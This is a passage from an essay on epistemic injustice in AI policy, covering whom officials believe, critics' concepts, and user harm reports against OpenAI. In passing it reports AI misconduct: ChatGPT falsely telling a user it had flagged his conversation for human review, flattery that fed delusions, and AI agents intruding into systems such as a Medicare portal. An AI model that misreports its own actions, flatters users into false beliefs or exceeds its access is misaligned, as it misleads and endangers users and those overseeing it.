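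Christman's *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions"* (2012) lists three sources of unfair credibility that Anderson thinks individual virtue cannot fix. One is unequal access to markers of credibility, the signs that hearers use to decide whom to trust. In one of Anderson's cases, a hearer gives less credibility to a speaker who uses non-standard grammar, because he takes grammar as a sign of education. The sign may be fairly reliable, but the speaker lacks it because her society denied people like her a decent education.

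In AI policy, experience with unreleased models is a marker of expertise. Officials may reasonably prefer a witness who has tested the model under discussion. But the company that developed the model decides who gets to test it, so it has some control over who looks like an expert.

Technical fluency can be another marker. In the same conference programme as Holman and Bruner, Anna de Bruyckere examines the models that governments use to plan for health care and an ageing population. She argues that these models set the standard for what counts as serious discussion, which disadvantages people who describe a problem in less technical, more ethical terms. Officials may fully understand these people and still find them less persuasive. A witness who describes what a chatbot did to her family could be at the same disadvantage at a hearing where everyone else cites test scores.

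Anderson's other two sources of injustice are ethnocentrism, or favouring one's own group, and the "shared reality bias", the tendency of people who meet often to converge in their views. Both are often harmless, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a shared outlook helps people who investigate something together. They cause injustice when groups are segregated by social inequality, because the advantaged group then rarely meets anyone who sees things differently. Officials who spend most of their working week with company staff could come to share those companies' sense of which risks are serious, even if nobody tries to persuade them. Anderson's remedy is to integrate the groups.

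### Being invited as a type

Officials sometimes invite people to speak without wanting to hear what they know. Davis (2016) argues in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons* that giving someone excess credibility because of a stereotype can be a testimonial injustice. In one of her examples, a man in a shop asks a woman where the dryer sheets are. She tells him she doesn't work there, and he replies that he knows, "but you're a woman!" He credits her with knowledge only because he treats her as interchangeable with other women.

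Davis also quotes the philosopher Uma Narayan, an Indian professor at a Western university. People asked her about Hindi films, goddess worship and Tibetan Buddhism, though she had studied none of them. When asked about Buddhism, she usually answered that she knew as little about it as the questioner probably knew about Mexican Catholicism.

Davis describes a harm she calls "compulsory representation", in which others accept someone as a speaker only if she offers the special perspective they expect from her group. Davis distinguishes including a particular person from including whoever fits a description, in which case anyone else of the same type would have done as well.

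Suppose a hearing on AI has one disabled witness, an expert on how governments buy software. The committee asks her only how disabled people feel about chatbots. This gives her too much credibility on that question, since she cannot speak for millions of people, and leaves her no chance to use her expertise. If her answer is weak, members may conclude that disability groups have little to contribute.

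Company witnesses are less likely to suffer the harm of being treated as the voice of a social group. People may ask a chief executive about subjects far outside his expertise, such as the future of education, but usually because they want his own view. An engineer from the same company could still suffer this harm if a committee treated her as the voice of all women in technology.

### What a head count can show

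Counting speakers is the easiest way to investigate who gets heard, but the result depends on how one counts. Suppose a hearing has ten witnesses, of whom six work for AI firms, three are academics and one represents consumers. Industry employees make up 60% of the witnesses, but if two of the academics have research grants from the firms, 80% have financial ties to industry. Both figures are correct, but one can calculate the second only if the academics disclose their funding. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticised an article for undisclosed industry ties, and that article's readers could not have worked out such a figure from its disclosures.

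It is also unclear what share of participants from industry would be fair. The largest technology companies employ so many AI specialists that a committee choosing specialists at random would probably hear from many company employees. The fair share also depends on the purpose of the meeting. Governments could hardly have obtained the safety promises made at the Seoul summit without inviting the companies, but a hearing on whether the companies had kept those promises would need different participants.

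Attendance at hearings is also a poor measure of influence. A committee may invite an executive to criticise him, and a firm that never testifies may get what it wants in private meetings. Records of meetings and lobbying expenses are slightly better measures because they show how hard a firm tried, but firms may spend the most on the fights they are losing.

Changes to a draft are better evidence. Suppose a draft rule gives firms three days to report an incident, only the firms ask for thirty, and the final rule allows thirty. The firms probably had some influence. But this does not establish a credibility excess, because they may have had a good argument. The Frontier Model Forum's warning that short deadlines produce unreliable reports is at least reasonable. To show excess, a critic would have to find out whether officials checked the argument, and whether they would have accepted one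 of the same quality from someone else.

Adding seats for outsiders may therefore increase their number without changing much else. Christman thinks Anderson's structural remedies need support from the people who have to carry them out. He gives the example of affirmative action in the United States, which was less effective because many white people did not accept the reasons for it and resisted it. A committee chairman who resents a rule about outside witnesses can comply with it by calling them last, when most members have gone home.

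### When insiders deserve more belief

Industry insiders have also disclosed dangers that others had not noticed. Services Australia learned from OpenAI that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal. Anthropic told two organisations about intrusions by its models that neither had noticed. An official who dismissed everything firms say as self-interested would have been badly wrong to dismiss these disclosures.

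A firm that is reluctant to admit problems deserves a lot of belief when it admits one. In the invented example, the firm declines to call a model safe in 80 of the 200 hazardous cases and 16 of the 800 safe ones. When it declines, the chance of a hazard is 80 in 96, or about 83%. If the official dismisses the admission as publicity and keeps his estimate at 20%, he is wrong by 63 percentage points. The trusting official who put the chance at 2.5% instead of 13% was wrong by only about 11.

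Distrust of insiders can be unfair as well as mistaken. Kristin Voigt, another contributor to the Bristol conference, discusses medical journals that ask authors to declare personal interests as well as financial ones. Some authors have declared their politics, their class background or whether they smoke. Voigt argues that such declarations can prejudice readers against an author's work, and that they imply that people who share the declared trait deserve less credibility. An official has good reason to ask whether an engineer owns shares in the company whose model she is defending. But if he discounts what she says because he finds people from Silicon Valley arrogant, he may do her a testimonial injustice, even though she works for a powerful company.

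But firms can also gain from alarm. A warning may make a product sound powerful, or help justify rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Suppose the firm in the example starts warning about 20% of its safe models instead of 2%. It now warns about 160 safe models and the same 80 hazardous ones, so a model that gets a warning has only a 33% chance of being hazardous. An official who still assumes that the firm never exaggerates will put the chance at 83%. He again gives the firm too much credibility, but this time he overestimates the danger and may restrict a harmless product.

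The right amount of trust in a firm depends on how often its assurances and warnings turn out to be correct. Individual cases give some idea, such as the false police tip that Anthropic found after reporting the results of its search.

Even a long list of embarrassing cases would not be enough to calculate the rates. The 13% in the example depends on all 904 assurances, including the 784 that were correct, and correct assurances are rarely reported. An official deciding how far to trust a firm needs a record of everything it has told him about its models, and someone outside the firm to check how those models turned out.

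## Whether critics who focus on present harms are refused a hearing

Some critics study the damage AI is already doing, such as discrimination and labour abuse, and have spent years developing concepts to describe it. Officials can invite these critics and believe everything they say, yet still describe the problem in a company's words. If firms could use the critics' concepts but refuse to, the critics may suffer what Dotson calls contributory injustice. Firms have not treated all of these concepts the same way, so each concept needs its own assessment.

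### What firms did with three concepts

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when software treats people worse because of traits such as race or sex. Representational harm is the demeaning portrayal of a group, even if nobody loses a job or a loan. When the information scholar Safiya Umoja Noble searched Google for "black girls" around 2010, the results were largely pornographic. *Blackness and AI* credits her, Ruha Benjamin and others with documenting how algorithms discriminate, particularly against black people. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) dates the first mainstream news reports of biased machine learning to 2013.

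Firms adopted this concept and then narrowed it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported scores on BBQ, a set of test questions about social bias, in their system cards. One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The passage gives no clue, so a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. The test is useful, but a model could get every question right and still help an employer screen out black applicants, and no score can address a critic's objection that the employer should not be using such a system at all.

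Ghost work is human labour that makes an AI system look automatic. In *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, Mollema (2025) describes how firms outsource it to poorer countries, where people label images, correct classifications and judge whether a model's answers are true and clear. He counts this as epistemic labour and objects that the workers do not get due credit for it.

Firms have mostly renamed ghost work. In their technical papers, they call the workers "labelers", "annotators" or "raters". These words are accurate, but they only name a task, whereas "ghost work" implies that somebody has kept the worker out of sight, so the criticism is lost. OpenAI did thank its labelers by name in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who coined "ghost work", worked for Microsoft's research arm, so at least one large firm almost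 certainly knew the term.

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use the term "data colonialism" to compare the way companies take data from people's lives with the way colonial powers took land and resources. Firms seem to have ignored the comparison, though it would be reasonable to debate it. They could object that a farmer who loses his land can no longer farm it, whereas someone whose messages a company copies still has them. Couldry and Mejias could answer that colonisers also imposed terms on people who had never agreed to them.

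### What the risk frameworks leave out

The critics' requests look very different from the firms' own risk policies. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) recommends that developers weigh environmental impact and financial cost first, document their training data carefully, and check before building a system whether it would support the values of the people it affects.

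OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Discrimination in hiring is an old problem that builds up slowly, so it would not qualify however many people it affected. Meta's 2025 framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic's 2026 policy is about catastrophic risks.

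A firm's policy on catastrophes can leave out discrimination, just as a fire code leaves out wage theft, provided the firm deals with discrimination elsewhere. Firms do this to some extent by reporting bias scores in system cards. But their catastrophe policies commit them to act if a model crosses a threshold, while they usually report bias scores without committing to act on them.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and Google

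Bender and colleagues' paper is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote it with colleagues including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team. They argued that such models are expensive, use a lot of energy, contain dangerous biases that nobody can trace, and can deceive people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Stochastic parrot*. They also argued that the models are "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string likely words together without understanding them.

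In October 2020, the authors submitted the paper to a conference. Google's managers then told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She refused, and Google fired her nine days before the conference accepted the paper, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*.

Google said that Gebru had resigned. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He wrote that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted in the review, and offered to agree a leaving date if Google refused. Google refused and ended her employment at once, citing an email in which she had criticised its treatment of women and minority staff. Gebru replied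 that she had never resigned. Both sides say she set conditions, so the dispute is partly over whether an offer to leave later counts as a resignation.

Dean objected to the paper's content, which is some evidence of reasoned disagreement. However, the usual remedy for missing references is to add them, so demanding a withdrawal was out of proportion to the fault. Google also had a commercial interest in the models the paper criticised, but an outsider cannot tell how much that interest mattered without the reviewers' messages.

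Elsewhere the paper got plenty of attention. The computer scientist Goldberg (2021) published a response, *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, in January, before the conference had taken place, and correctly predicted that the controversy would make the paper very widely read. Bender collects press coverage and translations on a page also called *Stochastic Parrots*.

Of the paper's claims, the one about understanding has held up worst. Bender and Alexander Koller had earlier supported it by imagining an octopus that listens in on telegrams between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and can soon pass for one of the islanders. Then one islander invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building it, and asks how it worked and how to improve it. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it cannot try the design and can only imitate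 earlier replies. The blogger segyges, in *polly wants a better argument*, calls the stochastic parrot claim empirically false even for models that learned only from text. This seems right about models' abilities, given what they can now do in mathematics and programming. A defender could still say that none of those abilities amounts to understanding, but then the claim no longer predicts what a model will get wrong.

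The warning about costs has gained much more support. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) notes that communities across the United States have formed bipartisan coalitions against data centres. The recommendation to look beyond ever larger models had little effect on the leading firms, which kept building them.

### What happened to company ethics teams

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 for breaking its security rules by moving files out of the company. She had been searching her old emails for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) report that other firms later closed whole teams that studied the effects of AI on society, and ask how an outsider can recognise an ethics office that exists only for show.

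Drawing on organisation theory, they answer that an office has power if it helps the company cope with uncertainty, if nobody else could easily do its job, and if it is central enough that closing it would disrupt the rest of the organisation. They do not ask whether managers are sincere, because outsiders can observe behaviour more easily than intentions.

Google's 2019 ethics council is their main example of an office without power. Its members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year and give advice that Google's developers could ignore. But the council's critics got what they wanted, because Google dissolved it after nine days when people inside and outside the company objected to its membership.

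A shortage of money could instead explain some of the closures. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in 2023 while cutting about 10,000 jobs overall, and it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. But a company short of money still chooses what to cut, and on Biddle and colleagues' account, an office that is easy to cut probably already had little power.

### Which conditions fail

The table applies the five conditions for contributory injustice to the three concepts and to the paper.

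| Condition | Algorithmic discrimination | Ghost work | Data colonialism | The paper at Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firm has met it | Yes | Yes at Microsoft, probably elsewhere | Probably | Yes: reviewers read the draft |
| Firm could use it | Yes, and partly does | Yes | Unclear: it is hard to turn into a procedure | Yes |
| Refusal serves the firm | Partly: a narrow test is cheaper | Probably: credit invites questions about pay | Probably | Plausible but unproven |
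| Refusal damages the speaker | Somewhat | Yes, for the workers | Little, for the scholars | Yes inside Google, no outside |

The charge that critics are refused a hearing is weakest for algorithmic discrimination, because firms accepted the part of the concept they could measure. A lack of resources may partly explain why they stopped there, since a small team can run the bias benchmark BBQ overnight, while a study of what employers do with a model could take a year. That excuse is less convincing for firms that can afford to train the models.

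The main difficulty with data colonialism is that a firm may not be able to use the concept. A firm can start counting its annotators immediately, but it is less obvious what it would do differently if it accepted that it was a colonial power. Critics could help by specifying those changes.

Ghost work fits best, because the firms know who the workers are, could credit them, and benefit from not drawing attention to them. Reasoned disagreement doesn't plausibly explain the lack of credit, since nobody denies that people did the labelling. But the injustice is mainly to the workers, who know a good deal about where models go wrong and have no standing to say so, rather than to Gray and Suri, who published their book and kept their jobs.

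The paper meets the last condition only within Google. Gebru lost her place in the company's discussions, a serious loss, but Google did not keep her ideas from people outside the company. If a manager doubted her because she is a Black woman, that would be testimonial injustice, a separate charge that would need its own evidence.

### What "black box" can hide

Firms can also avoid a critic's question by answering a different one. Engineers often call an AI model a "black box" because nobody can fully explain how its calculations produce a particular answer. The sociologist Alondra Nelson argues that AI companies exploit this to make secrecy look like a technical necessity. In her abstract for Harvard's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), she argues that they blur the distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more research could reduce, and stochastic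 uncertainty, which no research could remove. She calls this "algorithmic agnotology", after the historian Robert Proctor's word for the deliberate production of ignorance.

A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so nobody can predict exactly what it will say to a certain teenager tonight, but anyone with access can estimate how often it says something dangerous. If it did so in one in 1,000 long conversations, a firm that ran 3,000 test conversations would have only about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. A firm that saw none could therefore be fairly confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000.

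Nelson's two categories leave out results that a firm has but has not published. A forum post about her work, *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message*, gives examples, including unpublished attempts to make models misbehave and internal monitoring logs. More research would not reduce the public's uncertainty about these results, because the research has already been done.

A mother who asks why a chatbot encouraged her son may be asking at least three things: why it produced those words, how often it responds like that to boys of his age, and whether the firm has tested for this. Perhaps nobody can answer the first question, and a spokesman who replies that AI is a black box addresses only that one. The firm could answer the second by running tests, and it already knows whether it has run them.

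One of METR's exchanges with Anthropic shows how misleading the phrase can be. Readers of the public sabotage report could have thought no one knew why Claude Opus 4.6 was more willing to help with safety research, but Anthropic explained the reason to METR in private.

Automated systems may also be opaque for reasons unrelated to the model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* points out that governments often buy these systems in secret, and that American freedom of information laws do not directly reach the companies that sell them. A resident could be unable to learn why a program cut her benefits even if its rules were simple.

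Still, firms do not always blur these categories. Anthropic's risk report lists specific uncertainties, such as how often its models recognise a test, and nobody has yet answered many questions about alignment. Nelson's analysis of company statements can show that firms conflate different kinds of ignorance, but showing that they do so on purpose requires internal records.

### A word that a government set

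Firms usually influence vocabulary by habit, but in September 2026 the US government tried to do so by order. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that President Trump signed an executive order on the 29th to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The order applies to the executive branch's letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts old rules, contracts and grants, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The legal definition is unchanged for now, though Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one.

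The order also commits the executive branch to "not acknowledge" the old term where the rule applies (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). This does not meet the conditions for contributory injustice, despite the resemblance, because "artificial intelligence" is the establishment's own term, which the computer scientist John McCarthy used in a 1955 research proposal. Some harm-focused critics dislike the term too. *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (Litt, 2026) argues that the usual language already puts too much weight on intelligence and too little on artifice.

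The order also hasn't stopped people from understanding one another. On 13 November, when a telecommunications failure had grounded every flight in the country, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be to blame. Mullin corrected the word to "SI" and then answered the question. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that federal web pages mix the two terms and that California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old one. In a YouGov poll reported by Lawler, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% "super intelligence". In Trump's earlier poll of his followers on Truth Social, 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" over "superior", but the existing name was not an option.

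The motive is clearer here than in any of the company cases. Lawler reports that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley fear a public backlash, and that the new label is meant to suggest promise without the old one's negative associations. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang adopted the label. Other companies told Lawler they would use it with the president and the federal government, but did not expect it to spread much further.

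Critics who worry about catastrophe may have the most to lose. They already used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses humans at nearly everything. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence. Under the order's definition, his proposal would ban spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu has promised that Congress will reserve "SI" for systems that surpass humans at nearly everything or come close, which would preserve the distinction.

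### "Doomer", "criti-hype" and who is marginalised

Critics who worry about catastrophe also get dismissive labels, most commonly "doomer", and some of these labels come from critics who focus on present harms. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, group "doomers" with "boosters" because both believe that AI is enormously powerful. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, similarly complains about executives who announce that a chatbot is too powerful to release. He argues that such talk, together with heavy use of jargon, leaves most people no choice but to take the industry's word, and that this is a hermeneutical injustice.

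His complaint about jargon is partly fair, but people who face too many terms are not in Carmita Wood's position. They can look up "agentic AI", whereas she had no term for what had happened to her. A claim that a model is too dangerous to release may also be true. A listener who dismisses it as marketing without asking what the tests found is treating safety researchers roughly the way this critic accuses firms of treating him.

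Critics who focus on present harms also have to put up with labels. Phan and colleagues discuss "ethics bashing", Elettra Bietti's term for wholesale attacks on tech ethics, and "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks. "Stochastic parrot" began as a claim about language models, and segyges complains that people now use it to dismiss all such models. A label can summarise an argument, as Bender and Hanna's does, but it becomes a way of refusing a hearing when the person using it could not state the view they are rejecting.

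Judging by the vocabulary firms use, they have listened much more to critics who focus on catastrophe than to those who focus on present harms. OpenAI publishes reports on misalignment, and its framework is built around the harms that catastrophe-focused critics fear. It is less certain how much these critics influence decisions. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the safety team that Jan Leike had co-led. That year, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote, in a letter quoted by Biddle and colleagues, that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns".

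Neither group of critics is obviously marginalised in the theory's sense of having an unfairly small part in making shared concepts. Nelson holds a chair at the Institute for Advanced Study, and Bender is a professor. Wealthy philanthropists have funded research on catastrophic risk for years, and many of those researchers work for the firms.

Phan and colleagues observe that "AI ethicist" is now a job title, but that much of the field depends on money from the companies it studies, and public funding is scarce. Australia's most prestigious award for early-career researchers goes to about 17% of applicants, and Phan and colleagues began their own book with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars. A scholar who relies on a firm for her next contract may choose milder concepts without anyone asking her to. This limits what she can contribute, but it would limit a well-connected white man in the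 same job just as much.

Both groups could still suffer the incidental kind of contributory injustice, which Catala illustrates with journals that reject a research method. An official might discard a report on loss of control because "doomers" wrote it, or a foundation that funds work on extinction might turn down a study of data labelling without considering it. Those would be local wrongs to people who have other places to publish. Data labellers mostly have no such outlets, and they fit the theory better than the professors who write about them.

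## Whether reports from users and affected communities are dismissed as anecdotes

AI researchers can publish their findings, but a person who has had a bad experience with a chatbot can usually offer only her own account. A firm or an official may call that account an anecdote, which can be a fair description of weak evidence or an excuse not to investigate.

### What one report can show

In spring 2025, Micky Small was using ChatGPT to work on screenplays when it told her that she was 42,000 years old and that it had been with her through many lifetimes. She was sceptical at first but came to find the messages compelling, and the episode lasted two months, according to OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026). If the messages are genuine, they show that ChatGPT can tell a user such things, which refutes any claim that its safeguards always work.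 Small is also the best authority on how the messages affected her.

Even if she is entirely honest and has kept every message, her account can't show how many other users have had such conversations. It also can't show what would have happened to her without ChatGPT, since people developed delusions long before chatbots existed.

### Who could supply the missing rate

Working out how common conversations like the one Small reported are requires the number of users who had them and the total number of users. Small knows of one case, while OpenAI has the conversations and knows how many people use ChatGPT. A firm that dismisses her report because it contains no rate is therefore asking her for a number that only the firm could work out. Her report would lack a rate whether the problem affected one user in a thousand or one in ten million, so the missing rate is not evidence that the problem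 is rare.

This argument does not establish that a report is true or that a hazard is common, and a firm can still object that someone has edited the messages. Firms also hold only part of the evidence. A log may show that a user talked about suicide, but usually not that she went to hospital the next day, which her family and doctors know. Measuring how often users come to harm therefore requires outside reports as well as the firm's data. Families may struggle to combine the two. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in June, alleges that parents can never request the information their child has given ChatGPT.

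A firm may also have data it has not examined. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and found that in March 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or distress. At that point nobody knew how often conversations showed self-harm or distress, though OpenAI could have calculated the rate.

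Firms more often answer a user's report with a figure about typical users than tell her outright that it is worthless without statistics. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that when eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, the company replied that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. That average could be accurate even if one teenager in a hundred used ChatGPT for five hours every day. If the other 99 used it for ten minutes a day, the average would be about 13 minutes.

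The closest thing to an open dismissal happened inside OpenAI and concerned a study rather than a complaint. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, though this may be because lonely people use ChatGPT more. The researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to a version of the same article posted by the MIT Media Lab, some staff thought the study was too small and badly designed, and OpenAI did not act on the suggestion for months. They may have been right about the study, but OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and could have run a larger one.

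### Privacy and mistaken reports

A firm has to search private conversations to count the harmful ones, and users might reasonably prefer that it didn't. OpenAI plans to encrypt messages so that even the company cannot read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems and could pass only serious misuse and critical risks to a small team of human reviewers. These systems could presumably still count harmful conversations. If encryption did prevent a firm from counting them, the firm could no longer supply the missing rate, and the argument against it would lose its main premise. But the firm would also have no basis for claiming that the harm was rare. In any case, privacy is no reason to ignore a user who offers her own transcript.

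Some reports will be false. A user might invent a conversation, or leave out the message in which she asked the chatbot to play a character. OpenAI made a milder complaint about the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, saying that his parents had quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, PC Gamer reported. That is a sensible way to handle a disputed report. A firm can compare a complaint with its own log, so the risk of false reports is a reason to check them rather than ignore them. A firm with too many complaints to check could take a random sample. Even if 60 out of 100 were mistaken, it would still have found 40 valid complaints.

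Many harmed people never complain. Someone who believes a chatbot's flattery has no reason to report it. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT told Stein-Erik Soelberg he was not crazy to suspect his mother of poisoning him. He later killed her and then himself, so neither could report anything. Parents may also wrongly assume that a firm will warn them. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that ChatGPT's alerts did not reach parents.

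### How OpenAI handled complaints

The best-documented complaint came from Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto. In May 2025 ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks later let Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts, which run to more than a million words.

When Brooks realised that none of it was true, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had marked the conversation for human review. It has no ability to do this, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler (2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described a "severe psychological impact" and offered his transcripts. After an automated exchange, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. He protested that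 he was reporting psychological harm and received a general message about chatbots making things up. He tried a third time and got no further.

OpenAI's replies suggest that nobody there had absorbed what Brooks wrote, rather than that anyone thought he was lying or insane. Adler points out that OpenAI gets an enormous number of questions and that many of its support staff are not equipped to deal with users in crisis. Testimonial injustice requires a hearer who misjudges the speaker, and Brooks may not have had a hearer. His case looks more like the complaints that a clerk files under "other" because the firm has no category for them.

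Understaffing may also affect the people who review conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. Reviewers may therefore read a desperate message too late to help, even if they believe it.

OpenAI did act on some user reports. Around 2020, people who used Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, wrote in online forums that they needed their chatbots to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. OpenAI's staff debated the risk, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. In March 2025, Sam Altman received a burst of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he asked senior colleagues to investigate. The following month, users complained publicly that an update had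 made ChatGPT absurdly flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI released the update on a Friday and decided by Sunday to withdraw it. But the company went back to its March version, which Altman himself considered too sycophantic, and Brooks had his conversations with ChatGPT in May.

### What the lawsuits allege

Nine American states had sued OpenAI by mid-October 2026. Florida sued in June, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe without good grounds while it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. These suits show that some officials take users' reports seriously. So does an inquiry by several states into ChatGPT's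 effects on young and vulnerable people, described in ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

The number of suits is a poor measure of the evidence, however, because the eight states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. Florida's complaint draws largely on earlier lawsuits, news articles and academic studies, and retells the stories of Raine and Brooks. Apart from OpenAI's public statements, Florida makes its claims "upon information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but does not claim to know them first-hand.

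In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to start with the facts and to argue its case respectfully. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the company argued in the Raine case that Raine's own "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his injuries, and that its terms forbade users to ask for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer called this response disturbing and said OpenAI was trying to blame everyone else.

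The table separates what people have documented from what they have only alleged.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI answered Brooks's complaint with generic messages | His emails document it |
| ChatGPT cannot send a conversation to human reviewers, though it told Brooks it had | OpenAI confirmed that it lacks this function |
| ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking it would alert the authorities if he gave specific plans for suicide, then did not | Florida alleges it |
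| ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death | His parents allege it, and OpenAI denies it |
| OpenAI deceived the public about how safe ChatGPT is | Nine states allege it, and OpenAI points to its safeguards |

*OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the judge in an earlier lawsuit against Character.AI, another chatbot company, allowed most of a family's claims to proceed and rejected the argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. The judge did not decide whether the claims were true, and the family still had to prove them.

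### A small share of a very large number

OpenAI has published some of the missing rates. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show certain signs of distress in a given week. About 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
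| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Altman had written that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". The percentages are very small, but even the smallest represents 560,000 people. With a billion weekly users, the same percentages would give 700,000 people in the first row and 1.5 million in each of the others. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The figures OpenAI gave in reply to the states a year later describe typical teenagers and do not cover these signs.

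The estimates are also uncertain. As OpenAI explains, conversations like these are so rare that a system sensitive enough to find them will also flag many innocent ones. The true number would be 280,000 if half of the 560,000 were false alarms and the system missed nobody, or 1.12 million if every flag was correct but the system missed half the cases.

These estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the 1.2 million would have had suicidal thoughts anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. To estimate the harm, an outsider would need to know at least how often ChatGPT responds badly. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses in conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65%, but it didn't report the original rate. Suppose each of the 1.2 million people has one such conversation a week. If ChatGPT responded badly 10% of the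 time before the update, it would now respond badly to 42,000 people a week, compared with 4,200 if the original rate was 1%.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these estimates, which no law seems to have required. They also weaken the excuse that such conversations are too private to count. But they came about seven months after the strange emails to Altman. Before then, a user like Brooks could learn from the New York Times's June 2025 reporting that other users had experienced delusions, but not how common such cases were.

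### How drug safety uses reports

Drug regulators have long had to deal with reports of harm that don't show how often the harm occurs. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet*, a medical journal, that he had seen severe abnormalities in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, and asked whether other readers had seen the same. His evidence was anecdotal, but thalidomide did cause the abnormalities. In 1964 Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme for reporting suspected side effects.

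Someone who collects such reports often doesn't know how many people took each drug. One way round this is to compare drugs by what people report about them. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of one product's reports that mention a certain problem, divided by the share of all other products' reports that mention it:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports about the product that mention the problem, and b is the number that do not. The numbers c and d are the same counts for all other products.

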